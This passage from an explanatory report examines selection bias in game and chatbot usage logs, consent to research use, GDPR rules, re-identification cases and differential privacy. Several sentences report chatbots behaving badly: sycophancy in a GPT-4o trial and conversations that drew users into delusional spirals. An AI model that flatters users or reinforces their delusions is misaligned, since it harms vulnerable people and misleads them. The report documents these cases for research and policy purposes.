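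Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for this kind of error. It applies whenever someone uses the average of the people on record as an estimate for a whole population:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population on record, σ is the trait's standard deviation, and ρ is the correlation between having the trait and being on record. If people with the trait are more likely to appear in the log, ρ is positive and the estimate comes out too high. As long as the records are accurate, the formula is exact and needs no assumptions about how people got into the log.

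Suppose that half of a population of 100 million people would rather play games with others than alone. For a trait that half the population has, σ is 0.5. A company has logs for 10 million of these people, so f is 0.1 and √((1 − f)/f) is 3. If ρ is 0.05, the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. In the logs, 57.5 percent of people will prefer playing with others.

A small difference in coverage is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05. In this example, the log covers 11.5 percent of the people who prefer company and 8.5 percent of the people who don't. That difference would be easy to miss, especially since the company that keeps the log has no list of the people outside it.

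An estimate from 44 people chosen at random would typically be off by about the same 7.5 points, so the 10 million records are worth about 44 random ones. The general rule is

equivalent random sample ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

Meng writes that "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The usual margin of error, which assumes random sampling, would be 0.03 percentage points for 10 million people, so the company would report a wrong answer with great confidence.

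The number of people in the log also matters less than the share of the population they represent. These results all use a correlation of 0.05 and a trait that half the population has:

| People in the log | Population | Error, in percentage points | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 billion | 24.9 | 4 |
| 10 million | 100 million | 7.5 | 44 |
| 50 million | 100 million | 2.5 | 400 |
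| 90 million | 100 million | 0.8 | 3,600 |

Whose behavior the logs need to include depends on what they are used for. A company can get a good estimate of how often its chatbot gives its users bad advice from a random sample of its full logs. Non-users matter when a developer treats the same logs as evidence of what people in general want from AI.

ρ is hard to estimate because everyone in a log is on record, so the log alone can't show how being on record relates to the trait. Pollsters can work it out after an election, when they learn the true result. Using a large survey from before the 2016 American election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for a stated intention to vote for Donald Trump, a tenth of the size in the example above. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1 percent of eligible voters, would give an estimate about as accurate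 as answers from 400 people chosen at random.

Random selection works because it keeps the correlation tiny, typically around 0.0001 in a population of 100 million. Meng compares random selection to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough if the cook has stirred the pot. Surveys often fail to get a random sample too, because people refuse to answer. By one measure that Wang and colleagues cite, response rates for American telephone polls fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 9 percent in 2012.

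The correlation also differs between questions, even within the same log. The PowerWash data would greatly overstate how many people enjoy pretend cleaning, but they might show fairly accurately whether people play longer at weekends.

### Open Play

Several of these gaps add up in the Oxford project *Open Play*, even though the researchers worked hard to avoid them. Ballou, Földes and colleagues wanted to follow people's gaming across different services and compare it with their well-being.

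The researchers screened 34,922 members of two online survey panels in the United States and Britain. They wanted people aged 18 to 40 who played video games, did at least half of their playing on the services in the study, and would link their gaming accounts. Only 2,544 people, or 7 percent, qualified by linking an account that showed play within the previous two weeks. Of these, 1,978 also completed at least one survey. Participants from Prolific, one of the panels, earned £12 an hour, plus £5 for linking an account.

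Most of those who qualified, 1,852 people, linked only one gaming service. Another 604 linked two, and 88 linked three or more. What the researchers received depended on the service:

| Service | People with records | What the researchers got | What they didn't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 2,805 | Playing time for each game, hour by hour | Play that users kept private |
| Nintendo Switch | 1,442 | Game, start and end of each session | Games that Nintendo didn't publish |
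| Xbox (US only) | 326 | Start and end of each session, genre, age rating | The names of the games |
| iPhone | 95 | Daily totals, read from screenshots | More than half of the days |
| Android | 77 | Daily totals, read from screenshots | More than half of the days |

Some of these people had not played recently, and some linked an account but never returned for the surveys, so the numbers don't match the final sample.

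Nintendo and Microsoft supplied their records under data-sharing agreements, which Ballou and colleagues describe as the first of their kind. Microsoft replaced each game's title with a code, so a researcher can tell, for example, that someone plays the same shooting game every night, but not which one. Nintendo omitted more, leaving out games from other publishers. The paper gives their share of Switch play as 37 percent in one place and 42 percent in another. For Steam, the team built a web app that checked players' accounts every hour with their permission, so it didn't need an agreement with the company.

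The study has no data from PlayStation, which has about 19 percent of the gaming market, or from computer games outside Steam, which have about 11 percent. It also has no record of what players did inside any game. The paper reports 1.5 million hours of play, but its figures for each service add up to only about 960,000.

Men made up 63 percent of the American sample and 70 percent of the British one. The average participant was 26. The researchers began with quotas to match each country's ethnic makeup, but dropped them about halfway through because they couldn't find enough people who fit. By the final week of the 12-week study, a third of participants had stopped answering surveys, and more than half of the possible daily surveys were missing. If people tend to skip a survey when they feel low, the remaining answers will make the group look happier than it was.

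The raw telemetry needed a lot of cleaning. The team merged or removed 87 percent of the Xbox rows, most of them records of under five minutes created by events such as switching on a console with a paused game. On Steam, a fifth of the hours in which someone played contained more than 60 minutes of play, because people had several games open at once. The team scaled these down to 60 minutes. They couldn't detect when someone left a single game running unattended or when someone else used the account.

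Every two weeks, participants also estimated how long they had played on the services they had linked. Earlier studies have found that people often misjudge their playing time, but the telemetry here is also incomplete, so either could explain a difference between the two. Someone who remembers ten hours on a Switch when Nintendo's records show six may be overestimating, or may have spent four hours on another publisher's game. Ballou and colleagues warn against treating the self-reports as the truth, and use the comparison mainly to see where telemetry might be missing.

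Anyone can download and reuse the finished dataset, as long as they follow standard research ethics and don't try to identify the participants. The agreements also forbid Nintendo and Microsoft from linking participants' survey answers to the companies' own records.

Ballou and colleagues doubt that their sample represents players in general, but they can't say how much it differs, because nobody has established what typical gaming looks like. Game companies could help by publishing basic aggregate data, such as how playing time varies by age. But each company could cover only its own service, and its figures by age would be only as accurate as its records of customers' ages.

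### What public chat collections leave out

Researchers outside the AI companies have gathered chats in several ways, and each attracts different people or different conversations. WildChat collected them through a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. That is an unusual place to look for a chatbot, and its users seem to have been unusual too.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* compares WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. These are the shares of conversations on selected subjects among people who used each service on no more than ten days:

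| Subject | WildChat | Bing Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| Programming | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Entertainment | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| Small talk | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Travel | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Shopping | 0.6% | 1.7% |

WildChat clearly leans toward creative writing, but its users were not casual. They wrote a lot of code and rarely asked about holidays or shopping. In their mix of tasks and subjects, even WildChat's occasional users were more like Copilot's most active users than its occasional ones. Copilot is not a neutral baseline, though, because it came attached to a search engine, so people used it to look things up, and the study covered only its English-language version.

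This matters because developers use WildChat to train models and build tests for them. A model tuned on it could become very good at fiction and code but get little evidence about what people want when they plan a trip.

In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, to find 142,808 conversations that people had made public through the sharing links of five chatbot services, so they did not need to recruit anyone. They argue that people who know researchers are recording them may behave differently, whereas these users decided to share their conversations only after having them.

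That removes one bias but adds another, since people presumably share the conversations they find funny, impressive or useful to others. OpenAI's filter flags 2.9 percent of the collection's user messages as toxic, compared with 6.05 percent of WildChat's. People may be politer on the companies' own services, or they may avoid publishing chats that make them look bad. The collection also covers the services unevenly, with 102,740 conversations from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude.

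Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyzes a much larger collection of ordinary ChatGPT use, which looks quite different from WildChat. It covers 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 American adults between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common subject, at about one conversation in ten. The participants chose to join a research panel, so this sample is also self-selected, but at least they shared chats from a service they already used.

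Within one collection, the results depend on how researchers count. The share of conversations counted as health-related rose from 10 to 22 percent when Rutgers University included every conversation that touched on health, including emotional support. A difference of that size between two collections could come from different people or different definitions.

The AI Observatory, launched in 2026, tries to check AI companies' accounts of how people use their products. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions pooled 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. The conversations took place between 2023 and 2025 and involved 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. All 5,000 users had consented to the collection.

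The researchers compared their data with company reports and found that the reports tended to miss differences between models, and even in how people used a single company's models. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, told Guo about the companies' figures, "there is no independent source to corroborate it."

The Observatory is a useful but small start on such a source. It averages fewer than 500 conversations per model, spread over three years in which the models and their users changed a lot. Pooling datasets cancels out their biases only if those biases point in different directions. All seven datasets depend on people who agreed to share their chats, so they may all have too few of the same kinds of private conversations. If the Observatory's data and a company's data differ on how often people discuss their health, either could be closer to the truth.

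### Correcting a lopsided sample

Researchers can sometimes repair a sample by reweighting it, which means giving more weight to the kinds of people it has too few of. Suppose that 80 percent of the players in a log are men and 20 percent are women, in a country where the split is even. In the log, 30 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women prefer to play with others. The raw average is

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%

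Using the country's actual shares gives

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 45%

This works if the women in the log have the same preferences, on average, as women in general, and likewise for the men.

In the best-known demonstration, Wang and colleagues ran a poll on the Xbox games console for 45 days before the 2012 American presidential election, and 345,858 people answered at least once. Men made up 93 percent of respondents, compared with 47 percent of voters, and 65 percent of respondents were under 30, compared with 19 percent of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for the Republican, Mitt Romney.

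The researchers had asked each person about their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political views and vote in 2008. Every combination of answers defined a group, such as moderate white women over 65 in Ohio who had a college degree, belonged to neither party and had voted for Barack Obama. There were 176,256 groups, with an average of two respondents each.

Two people are too few to show how a group will vote. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that estimates each group's support for Obama partly from similar groups, so the estimate for the moderate women in Ohio draws on responses from moderate women in Michigan. They then weighted each group by its share of the electorate, using 2008 exit polls. The day before the election, the adjusted estimate was 0.6 percentage points from the actual result. It was close even for women over 65, who must have been uncommon on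 Xbox. The estimate gave Obama 49.5 percent of their vote, and the 2012 exit poll gave him 48.5 percent.

Reweighting can also correct false impressions of change. In a follow-up study of the same Xbox poll, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that much of the apparent shift in opinion during the campaign came from changes in how willing Democrats and Republicans were to respond, and little came from people changing their minds.

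Chatbot logs can be misleading in the same way. On Bing Copilot, users' sentences and conversations became about 50% longer on average over six months of 2024. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* followed individual users and found that they hardly changed. The averages rose because newcomers had different habits from the people who had joined earlier. A company that tracked only the averages could easily conclude that its existing users had begun to want more complex things.

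### When reweighting fails

The Xbox poll had advantages that logs rarely have. The researchers knew how each person had voted four years earlier, which is an excellent predictor of their next vote, and how common each group was among voters. They could also check their estimates against the election result. WildChat records country and language but not age, sex or occupation, so nobody could adjust it in the same way. There is also no comparable result for checking estimates of what people want from AI.

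The more basic problem is that people within a group may differ in ways nobody measured. Return to the log in which 60 percent of the women prefer to play with others. Women who like company may be much more likely to play this game in the first place, and the true figure for all women may be 40 percent. If the figure for men is right, the true average is

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 40% = 35%

The raw average of 36 percent was nearly correct because two errors happened to cancel out. Reweighting fixed only one of them, which raised the estimate to 45 percent, ten points too high. The researcher cannot detect this error from the log.

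Economists use chatbot logs to measure how exposed each occupation is to AI, then test whether employment has changed more in the exposed ones. Yin and Ogut repeated such an analysis, changing only the chatbot logs used to measure exposure. The estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9. Switching from Claude's consumer logs to its business logs changed whether AI appeared to raise or lower employment.

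They then reweighted the logs to match the number of people in each occupation. The estimated effect shrank by 42 percent with Microsoft Copilot's logs and by 93 percent with Anthropic's, which made the latter estimate indistinguishable from zero. Conclusions about the whole workforce had depended largely on which workers used each chatbot.

Their correction adjusts for differences between occupations but not within them. A nurse who talks to Claude every day may do different work from a nurse who never does, and counting the first nurse's conversations more heavily won't show what the second one does. No representative survey yet records workers' time on each task in a form that Yin and Ogut could match to the logs. So they can give only a range for the true effect, and even that range assumes the bias within occupations is in the same direction as the bias between them.

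The same limit applies to using logs to learn what people want from AI. Suppose older people who distrust chatbots don't use them. A developer could give the older users in its log more weight, but they would still be older people who trust chatbots enough to use them. Someone would have to ask the others what they want. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality samples far more weight than their size suggests. A random survey of a few hundred people that included non-users could reveal more about what non-users want than another million chats.

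## What did the people in the logs agree to, and can they stay anonymous?

Almost everyone in these logs agreed to something, but few agreed to take part in a study. The PowerWash Simulator players did, by volunteering to use a version of the game built for research. Bleeding Edge players only accepted the end user license agreement, the contract that people usually click through before playing. Microsoft says the game recorded a match if the player had agreed to it. The researchers worked with the company's compliance staff on using the recordings responsibly, but Microsoft doesn't mention asking players separately about research. The game came out in 2020 and the idea for Muse dates from December 2022, so the first players couldn't have known they were helping to train it.

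Medal lets its users choose whether General Intuition's models can learn from their clips and from labels for what happens in them, such as "player moved forward." It tells users that they own this data and can opt out at any time in the settings, which "will remove all of your past data." Medal never states the default, but the setting is probably on at first, since users are told they can "turn this off." Medal also doesn't explain what happens to a model that has already learned from a deleted clip. A clip of a team match shows the other players too, and Medal describes no way for them to object.

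In August 2026, the livestreaming site Twitch turned on a setting that lets its owner, Amazon, train AI on streamers' content. Parrish (2026), in *Streamers Are Telling Twitch How Much They Hate That Generative AI Training*, reports that Twitch made no formal announcement and put the setting deep in its security menu. When someone asked why streamers had to opt out, chief product officer Mike Minton replied, "If it was opt-in, nobody would opt in." Opting out covers only a streamer's own channel, so anything they type in another streamer's chat can still be used for training. Streamers began tagging their channels "aioptedout" to show where it was safe to talk, and a request to make AI features optional drew more than 15,000 votes on Twitch's feedback forum.

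Minton's answer is a good reason not to treat an unchanged setting as agreement. If he is right, nearly all of the data comes from people who don't know about the setting or haven't got round to changing it.

### What chatbot users agreed to

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, analyzed 28 policies, notices and help pages from six American AI developers. They concluded that all six train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon comes from a notice in its chatbot, as its written policies don't mention the practice. Business customers are typically opted out by default.

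| Company | Clear way to opt out of training | How long it keeps most chats | Chats of users aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Indefinitely | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Yes | 30 days after opting out, otherwise five years | Doesn't accept users under 18 |
| Google | Unclear | 18 months, unless the user changes it | Trains on them only if the child opts in |
| Meta | Not specified | Indefinitely | Probably trains on them |
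| Microsoft | Yes | For a limited time | Doesn't train on them |
| OpenAI | Yes | Indefinitely | Probably trains on them |

"Unclear" in the table means the paper gives conflicting answers. The policies date from May 2025, except Anthropic's, which changed later that year. Companies revise these policies often. Every company seems to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

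Few users probably knew all this, because OpenAI spread its rules on chat data over at least six documents and people rarely read even one. OpenAI's policy does allow it to remove identifying details from personal data and use the result for research, and Anthropic's has a similar clause. The companies' own studies of their logs presumably rely on terms like these.

Children are a harder case because, as King and colleagues point out, they can't legally consent to having their chats used for training. Rules about age also work only if the company knows the user's age. Anthropic bars minors but didn't check ages when people opened an account. An adult's account can also contain a child's requests, and the request for a bedtime story about a crab may be an example.

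People who appear in someone else's chats have no setting that lets them opt out. A user who asks how to help a sister with a drinking problem has told the company about the sister. The user can agree to share the conversation, but not on the sister's behalf, and removing her name does little to protect her if someone can identify the user.

### Does the use fit the setting?

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity asks whether a use of information fits the setting in which people gave it, rather than whether they clicked "agree". It describes any movement of information by five things: what kind of information it is, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, and on what terms. A patient who tells a doctor about heavy drinking expects the doctor to tell a specialist. Telling the patient's employer the same fact would be wrong because the employer is not an appropriate recipient.

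Consent is only one of the possible terms, so on this view a license agreement doesn't make every later use appropriate, and a use nobody explicitly approved isn't necessarily a breach.

Collections built from public sharing links, such as SHARECHAT, have a weakness under this theory. Someone who makes a link to show a friend a funny conversation expects the friend to read it. In August 2025, researchers discovered that Google was listing shared ChatGPT conversations in its search results, including some with passport numbers and medical records. The conversations were technically public, but many of the people in them probably hadn't expected strangers to read them. An earlier collection, ShareGPT, was withdrawn because it contained social security numbers and other personal details.

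Chatbots are so new that the privacy norms around them are still unclear. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users about these norms. About 82 percent considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and 47 percent had asked ChatGPT for health or wellness advice.

Each participant then read 30 short scenarios in which someone obtained their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate this was on a 100-point scale. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented. The starting point for the comparison was a hospital that had asked for consent, anonymized the chats, removed personal details and wanted to improve people's experience with AI. That scenario scored about 41. These are the changes in the score when one detail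 changed:

| Detail changed | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Purpose is studying AI's risks to society | +0.4 |
| Purpose is training future AI models | −0.4 |
| Purpose is personalizing advertising | −0.7 |
| User is informed but not asked | −0.4 |
| User is not informed | −4.2 |
| Chats are not anonymized | −1.4 |
| Personal details are left in | −2.0 |

Participants didn't judge safety research more favorably than advertising, since the differences between purposes were too small to distinguish from chance. They didn't favor university researchers or charities over big technology companies either. Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details mattered a little. Dropping all three safeguards would lower the score from 41, which is already below the midpoint, to about 34.

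Tran and colleagues interpret this as a demand for proper procedures regardless of who receives the data. That may be right, but anyone who reads 30 nearly identical paragraphs is likely to start skimming, which would shrink every difference in the ratings. The participants were also judging hypothetical cases. The more surprising result is that informing people scored almost as well as asking them first, so participants objected mainly to people not being told.

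### Does safety research need fresh consent?

The best-known dispute over research on platform users began in June 2014, when researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published an experiment on 689,003 people. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had hidden some positive posts from some users' feeds and some negative posts from others'. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones, but the effect was at most about one word in a thousand.

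Nobody had asked the Facebook users in the experiment to take part. The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened an account. Cornell's ethics board didn't review the experiment, because Facebook had run it and Cornell's researchers had worked only with the results. After a public outcry, the journal's editor published a statement of concern that the study might not have fully respected informed consent and users' chance to opt out.

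Facebook's experiment changed what people saw in order to change how they felt. Reading old logs changes nothing for the people in them, though it can still expose them. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o on a small share of its users was therefore closer to the Facebook experiment than OpenAI's later replays of stored conversations were. Companies routinely run trials of this kind as product testing.

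Those who think log research should require new consent can argue that people confided in a chatbot to get help, and that a company isn't entitled to reuse their conversations without asking, even for a worthy purpose. "Safety research" is also a loose term, because the same analysis of users' complaints can make a model both safer and more profitable. A company that reviews its own projects has an interest in approving them.

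Asking everyone again has a serious drawback, however, because many people won't answer or will refuse. Most people in Voncken's survey didn't donate their chats. People with the most painful or embarrassing conversations may be the least willing to share them, and safety researchers often need those conversations most. Someone in the middle of a delusion may not be able to give meaningful consent, and at least one person in the delusional spirals study had died. Medical researchers face the same problem with old patient records, and ethics boards sometimes let them use the records without contacting patients if the risk is low and the study would otherwise be impractical.

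Ethics review seems an adequate substitute for consent when an independent board does it and researchers see only totals, but much less so when strangers will read whole conversations. In either case, companies could at least tell users about the research and give them a separate setting for it. OpenAI's replays left out users who don't allow training on their data. That respects their choice, but it also excludes people who object to commercial training but might have been happy to take part in a safety check.

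The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), doesn't generally require new consent for research. *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), an April draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), explains how the EU's privacy regulators interpret the law. They presume that reusing a company's data for scientific research is compatible with the purpose it was collected for. The company still needs a legal basis for the research, and consent given for the original purpose doesn't always carry over. One alternative is "legitimate interest," for which commercial research can qualify, but the company must weigh the value of the research against its effect on the people concerned.

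The project has to be real science, though. The EDPB looks for six things:

- a systematic method
- ethical standards
- results that others can check
- independent and qualified researchers
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and well-being
- the potential to contribute something new

One of its qualifying examples is a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, submits to ethics review and publishes the results. A retailer that analyzes its customers' purchases to plan its marketing doesn't qualify. By analogy, a published study of how often a chatbot encourages delusions would probably qualify, while a private analysis of how to keep users chatting wouldn't.

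The rules are stricter for health, religion, sexuality and other sensitive subjects, which come up in many chat logs. To use this data, researchers generally need explicit consent or a national or EU law that permits the work, unless people have clearly made the information public themselves. Consent can cover an area of research instead of a single project, but "for research purposes" alone is too vague, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch. Researchers can also ask for consent again as they plan each new project, which the EDPB calls dynamic consent. People keep the right to have their data erased, but a company can refuse if erasing it would seriously impair the research.

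The GDPR also protects the sister in the earlier example. A company that gets information about someone from another person normally has to tell the person the information is about, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A chatbot company often couldn't identify the sister, so these exceptions would presumably apply a lot.

All this may change, because the EU is negotiating amendments to the GDPR that would define scientific research in the law itself. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, describes a dispute in the European Parliament between members who want to confirm that building and testing AI can count and members who want to exclude it. The outcome matters to alignment researchers because much of their work is training and testing models. Wyber, who writes on behalf of a group representing researchers and libraries, argues that excluding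 AI would conflict with Europe's efforts to recruit AI scientists.

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its position in October 2026. Its text would also ease the use of personal data for training AI. The privacy group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). In November, Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* asked the negotiators to define research by its methods, not by its expected contribution to innovation.

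### How records without names get them back

Whether people agreed to share their records would matter less if nobody could identify them from those records. In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for researchers to study. It had replaced each username with a number. *New York Times* reporters used the searches of user 4417749, including those for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold, to identify her as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. She confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL took the file down within days, but other people had already copied it.

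AOL's mistake looks obvious in hindsight because searches contain names and places. Netflix made a subtler mistake that same year, when it released about 100 million film ratings from 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. The data contained only subscriber codes, film titles, ratings and dates.

Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 how little an outsider would need to know to find someone in the Netflix Prize dataset. Eight of a subscriber's film ratings, with dates accurate to within two weeks, were enough to pick out a single record 99 percent of the time, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong. They also compared the data with public reviews on IMDb and found two people whose records almost certainly matched. The EDPB cites their paper in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) and warns that inaccurate data can still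 be used to identify people.

Game libraries have the same weakness. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five games from a catalog of 1,000, roughly a thousand for every person on Earth. Real libraries are less distinctive because many players own the same hits, but each obscure game narrows down who a player could be. Some people leave their Steam profiles public, and someone could match those profiles to a game log to identify players, as researchers did with IMDb and Netflix's ratings. Phone apps can identify people in the same way. Almost everyone has a messaging app, but far fewer people have an app for a particular local bus company, one for a rare illness and one for learning Welsh.

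Timing can be just as revealing. If player a91f, from the PowerWash table, had been streaming that evening, anyone with the video could see the drainpipe come clean at 19:42:31 and look for a row with the same time. One or two matches would connect the streamer's name to everything else under that code, including any answers about mood. The EDPB gives a similar example of an app that deletes users' names but keeps their movements for 24 hours. A track that returns to the same house every night and the same office every working day shows where somebody lives and works.

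Chats are even harder to anonymize, because people describe their lives in them. King and colleagues mention that reporters interviewed contract workers who reviewed conversations for Meta, and identified at least one user from the material.

This is awkward for alignment research because the long, detailed logs that are useful for studying how someone's preferences change also make that person easy to identify.

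### What the defenses cost

Removing names, email addresses and phone numbers is easy and worthwhile, but the AOL and Netflix cases show that it doesn't always prevent people from being identified. To follow a person over time, researchers also need a code that links their records, and those linked records keep the pattern of behavior that can identify the person. Unity gives players a new code in each game, so researchers can't follow someone from one game to another. A chatbot company could change its users' codes every month, but researchers would then miss a user whose mentions of depression increased over six months.

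Another defense is to publish only totals for groups above a minimum size, such as 50 people. This protects people reasonably well if the company publishes a single table. If it publishes several, an outsider can sometimes subtract one total from another to work out one person's figure. In an example from the EDPB, a company reveals that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total and that a team of five of them earns €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000.

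Minimum sizes also hide rare behavior by design. With a threshold of 50, a pattern found in 19 people, like those in the delusional spirals study, would never appear. If each person spiraled in a different way, no single pattern might reach the threshold even with ten times as many users.

Secure rooms preserve much more detail. They are controlled computer systems, now usually remote, where approved researchers can analyze detailed records but can't take them away. The EDPB describes a public agency that holds pupils' grades and notes by teachers and school nurses on the pupils' behavior and well-being. Researchers submit a plan, sign a confidentiality agreement and work through a remote connection. They can download totals but not individual records, and they need ethical approval to see health data.

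In a room like this, researchers could study one person's conversations over a year, or a failure that happened only three times. But whoever runs the room has to trust the people they let in, and other scientists can't check the results without going through the same admission process. Researchers may also be unable to publish a quotation from a rare conversation, because the person who wrote it or a relative might recognize it.

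Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. The idea is to add random noise to each answer so that it would look much the same with or without any one person's records. Let D be a log, D′ the same log with one person's records removed, and M the procedure that produces the published answer. M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every such pair of logs and every set S of possible answers,

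P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, no answer can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's records as without them. Someone who thought there was an even chance that Alex was in the log could be at most about 73 percent sure after seeing the answer, whatever else they knew about Alex.

For a count, the usual method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical one with a sharp peak at zero. The typical size of the noise (its standard deviation) is

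√2 × k / ε

where k is the largest number of records that one person can add to the count. Suppose a company wants to publish how many conversations mentioned a particular conspiracy theory, with ε = 1. If it counts at most one conversation per person, the noise is about 1.4. If it counts up to 20, hiding one person means hiding up to 20 conversations, so the noise rises to about 28.

| Conversations counted per person | Typical noise | If the true count is 100 | If the true count is 100,000 |
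|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 28 | 28% | 0.03% |
| 250 | 354 | 354% | 0.4% |

The noise doesn't grow with the size of the log, so it hardly matters for common behavior. It could be tolerable for fairly rare behavior too. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 1,140 or so conversations. Noise of 28 is 2.5 percent of that count, and probably less than the classifier's own mistakes. But if they had divided those conversations equally among 20 languages, each group would have had 57, and the same noise of 28 would have been about half of each count.

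Long-running behavior is harder to study under such a limit. For people with about 250 conversations each, like those in the delusional spirals study, a limit of 20 conversations per person would discard more than 90% of their records, while a limit of 250 would add enough noise to hide any small count. One solution is to count people instead of conversations. The number of users who had at least ten conversations about the same delusion changes by at most one when somebody leaves the log, so the noise stays at 1.4 however much each person wrote. But researchers must know in advance which question to ask, and the company must be able to link conversations to accounts.

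Every extra question also weakens the guarantee. By the simplest accounting, a hundred answers with ε = 1 add up to ε = 100, which is almost no guarantee. Keeping the total at 1 would mean using ε = 0.01 for each answer, with noise of about 141 even at one record per person. This limit makes it hard to explore a log without a fixed plan, which is how researchers often find unexpected problems. Noise also can't make it safe to read a conversation, which a researcher has to do to learn how a chatbot drew someone into a delusion.

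### Europe's draft test for anonymous data

The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so companies have a strong reason to claim that their data is anonymous. The EDPB's draft guidelines on the subject date from 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), they are the first major update since 2014, and the public could comment on them until 30 October.

The draft has three tests for anonymity. The first is whether the data contains a combination of details that belongs to only one person. The second is whether anyone could link a record to information about the same person elsewhere, as Narayanan and Shmatikov did with IMDb. The third is whether someone could use the data to infer something about a particular person that could affect them. Data that passes all three is anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the company has to look more closely at whether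 someone could realistically identify anyone from it.

Detailed telemetry will usually fail the first test. The EDPB treats all the data known to relate to one person as a single record, even if it fills many rows of a table, and notes that longer records are more likely to be unique. A PowerWash player's thousands of rows therefore count as one record, and no other player will have cleaned the same window frames at the same times.

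The third test allows general findings. If a survey shows that green is a popular color, someone might guess that Connor likes green, but the guess doesn't depend on Connor's answers. The EDPB suggests checking whether an inference about a person could still be made after removing that person's records, which is close to the idea behind differential privacy. Research on what people in general want from AI is therefore compatible with anonymity in principle, but publishing the evidence behind it is difficult.

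The EDPB's draft allows some risk, but the chance of identifying any person in the dataset must be insignificant in practice. Open Play's participants gave informed consent, and its terms ban identifying them. By the EDPB's standard, such a ban can support technical protections but can't replace them. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would bother trying to identify people, and expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and faster. The reporters who identified Thelma Arnold had to read her searches themselves, whereas an agent could go through every user in the file.

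Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it. If a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent institute that has no realistic way to identify the patients, the data can be personal for the hospital and anonymous for the institute. The European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the existing one.

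Data holders mainly need a recipient who can't easily pass the data to somebody who could identify the people in it. A company that posts a log online has to consider every possible reader, including players' friends, journalists and criminals. If it instead lets a few researchers analyze the log in a secure room, it has far fewer people to consider, though it remains responsible for the original records.

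## Who can study these logs now, and on what terms?

How much someone can learn from a log depends heavily on who employs them. The data holder's own researchers may be able to read people's complete histories, while most outsiders get a sample or a table of totals. Employees can also experiment on live users, as Meta's team did with its heart-seeking chatbots. Even with a perfect copy of Meta's logs, outsiders could only have estimated the effect.

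Insiders can also rerun an analysis, as OpenAI's researchers could when their forecast for calculator hacking went wrong. An outsider who receives one set of results and notices something strange may have to file a new application to rerun the analysis.

Companies with several products can also link records across them. Google runs Gemini, YouTube and a search engine, so it could in principle check whether people who ask Gemini about a symptom go on to search for a doctor. That would show some of what happens after a chat. In the EU, the largest companies need users' consent to combine data across services.

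In OpenAI's replay study, forecasts based on WildChat were useful but less accurate than those based on the company's own logs, which gives a rough idea of how much inside access matters. But employees usually need the company's permission to publish what they find.

### Private agreements and public interfaces

Outsiders get the access closest to an employee's through a private agreement with the company. Open Play had such agreements with Nintendo and Microsoft, and Anthropic ran a pilot in 2026 that let outsiders study its logs. The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology, complains that these partnerships are one-off and temporary, and that researchers need contacts inside the company even to ask for one. It also worries that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

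Researchers also have to trust that the data is complete. In 2021, academics discovered that data Facebook had given them left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it couldn't determine. Facebook apologized and called the omission an error. The researchers caught it only because some of the numbers didn't match figures Facebook had published elsewhere.

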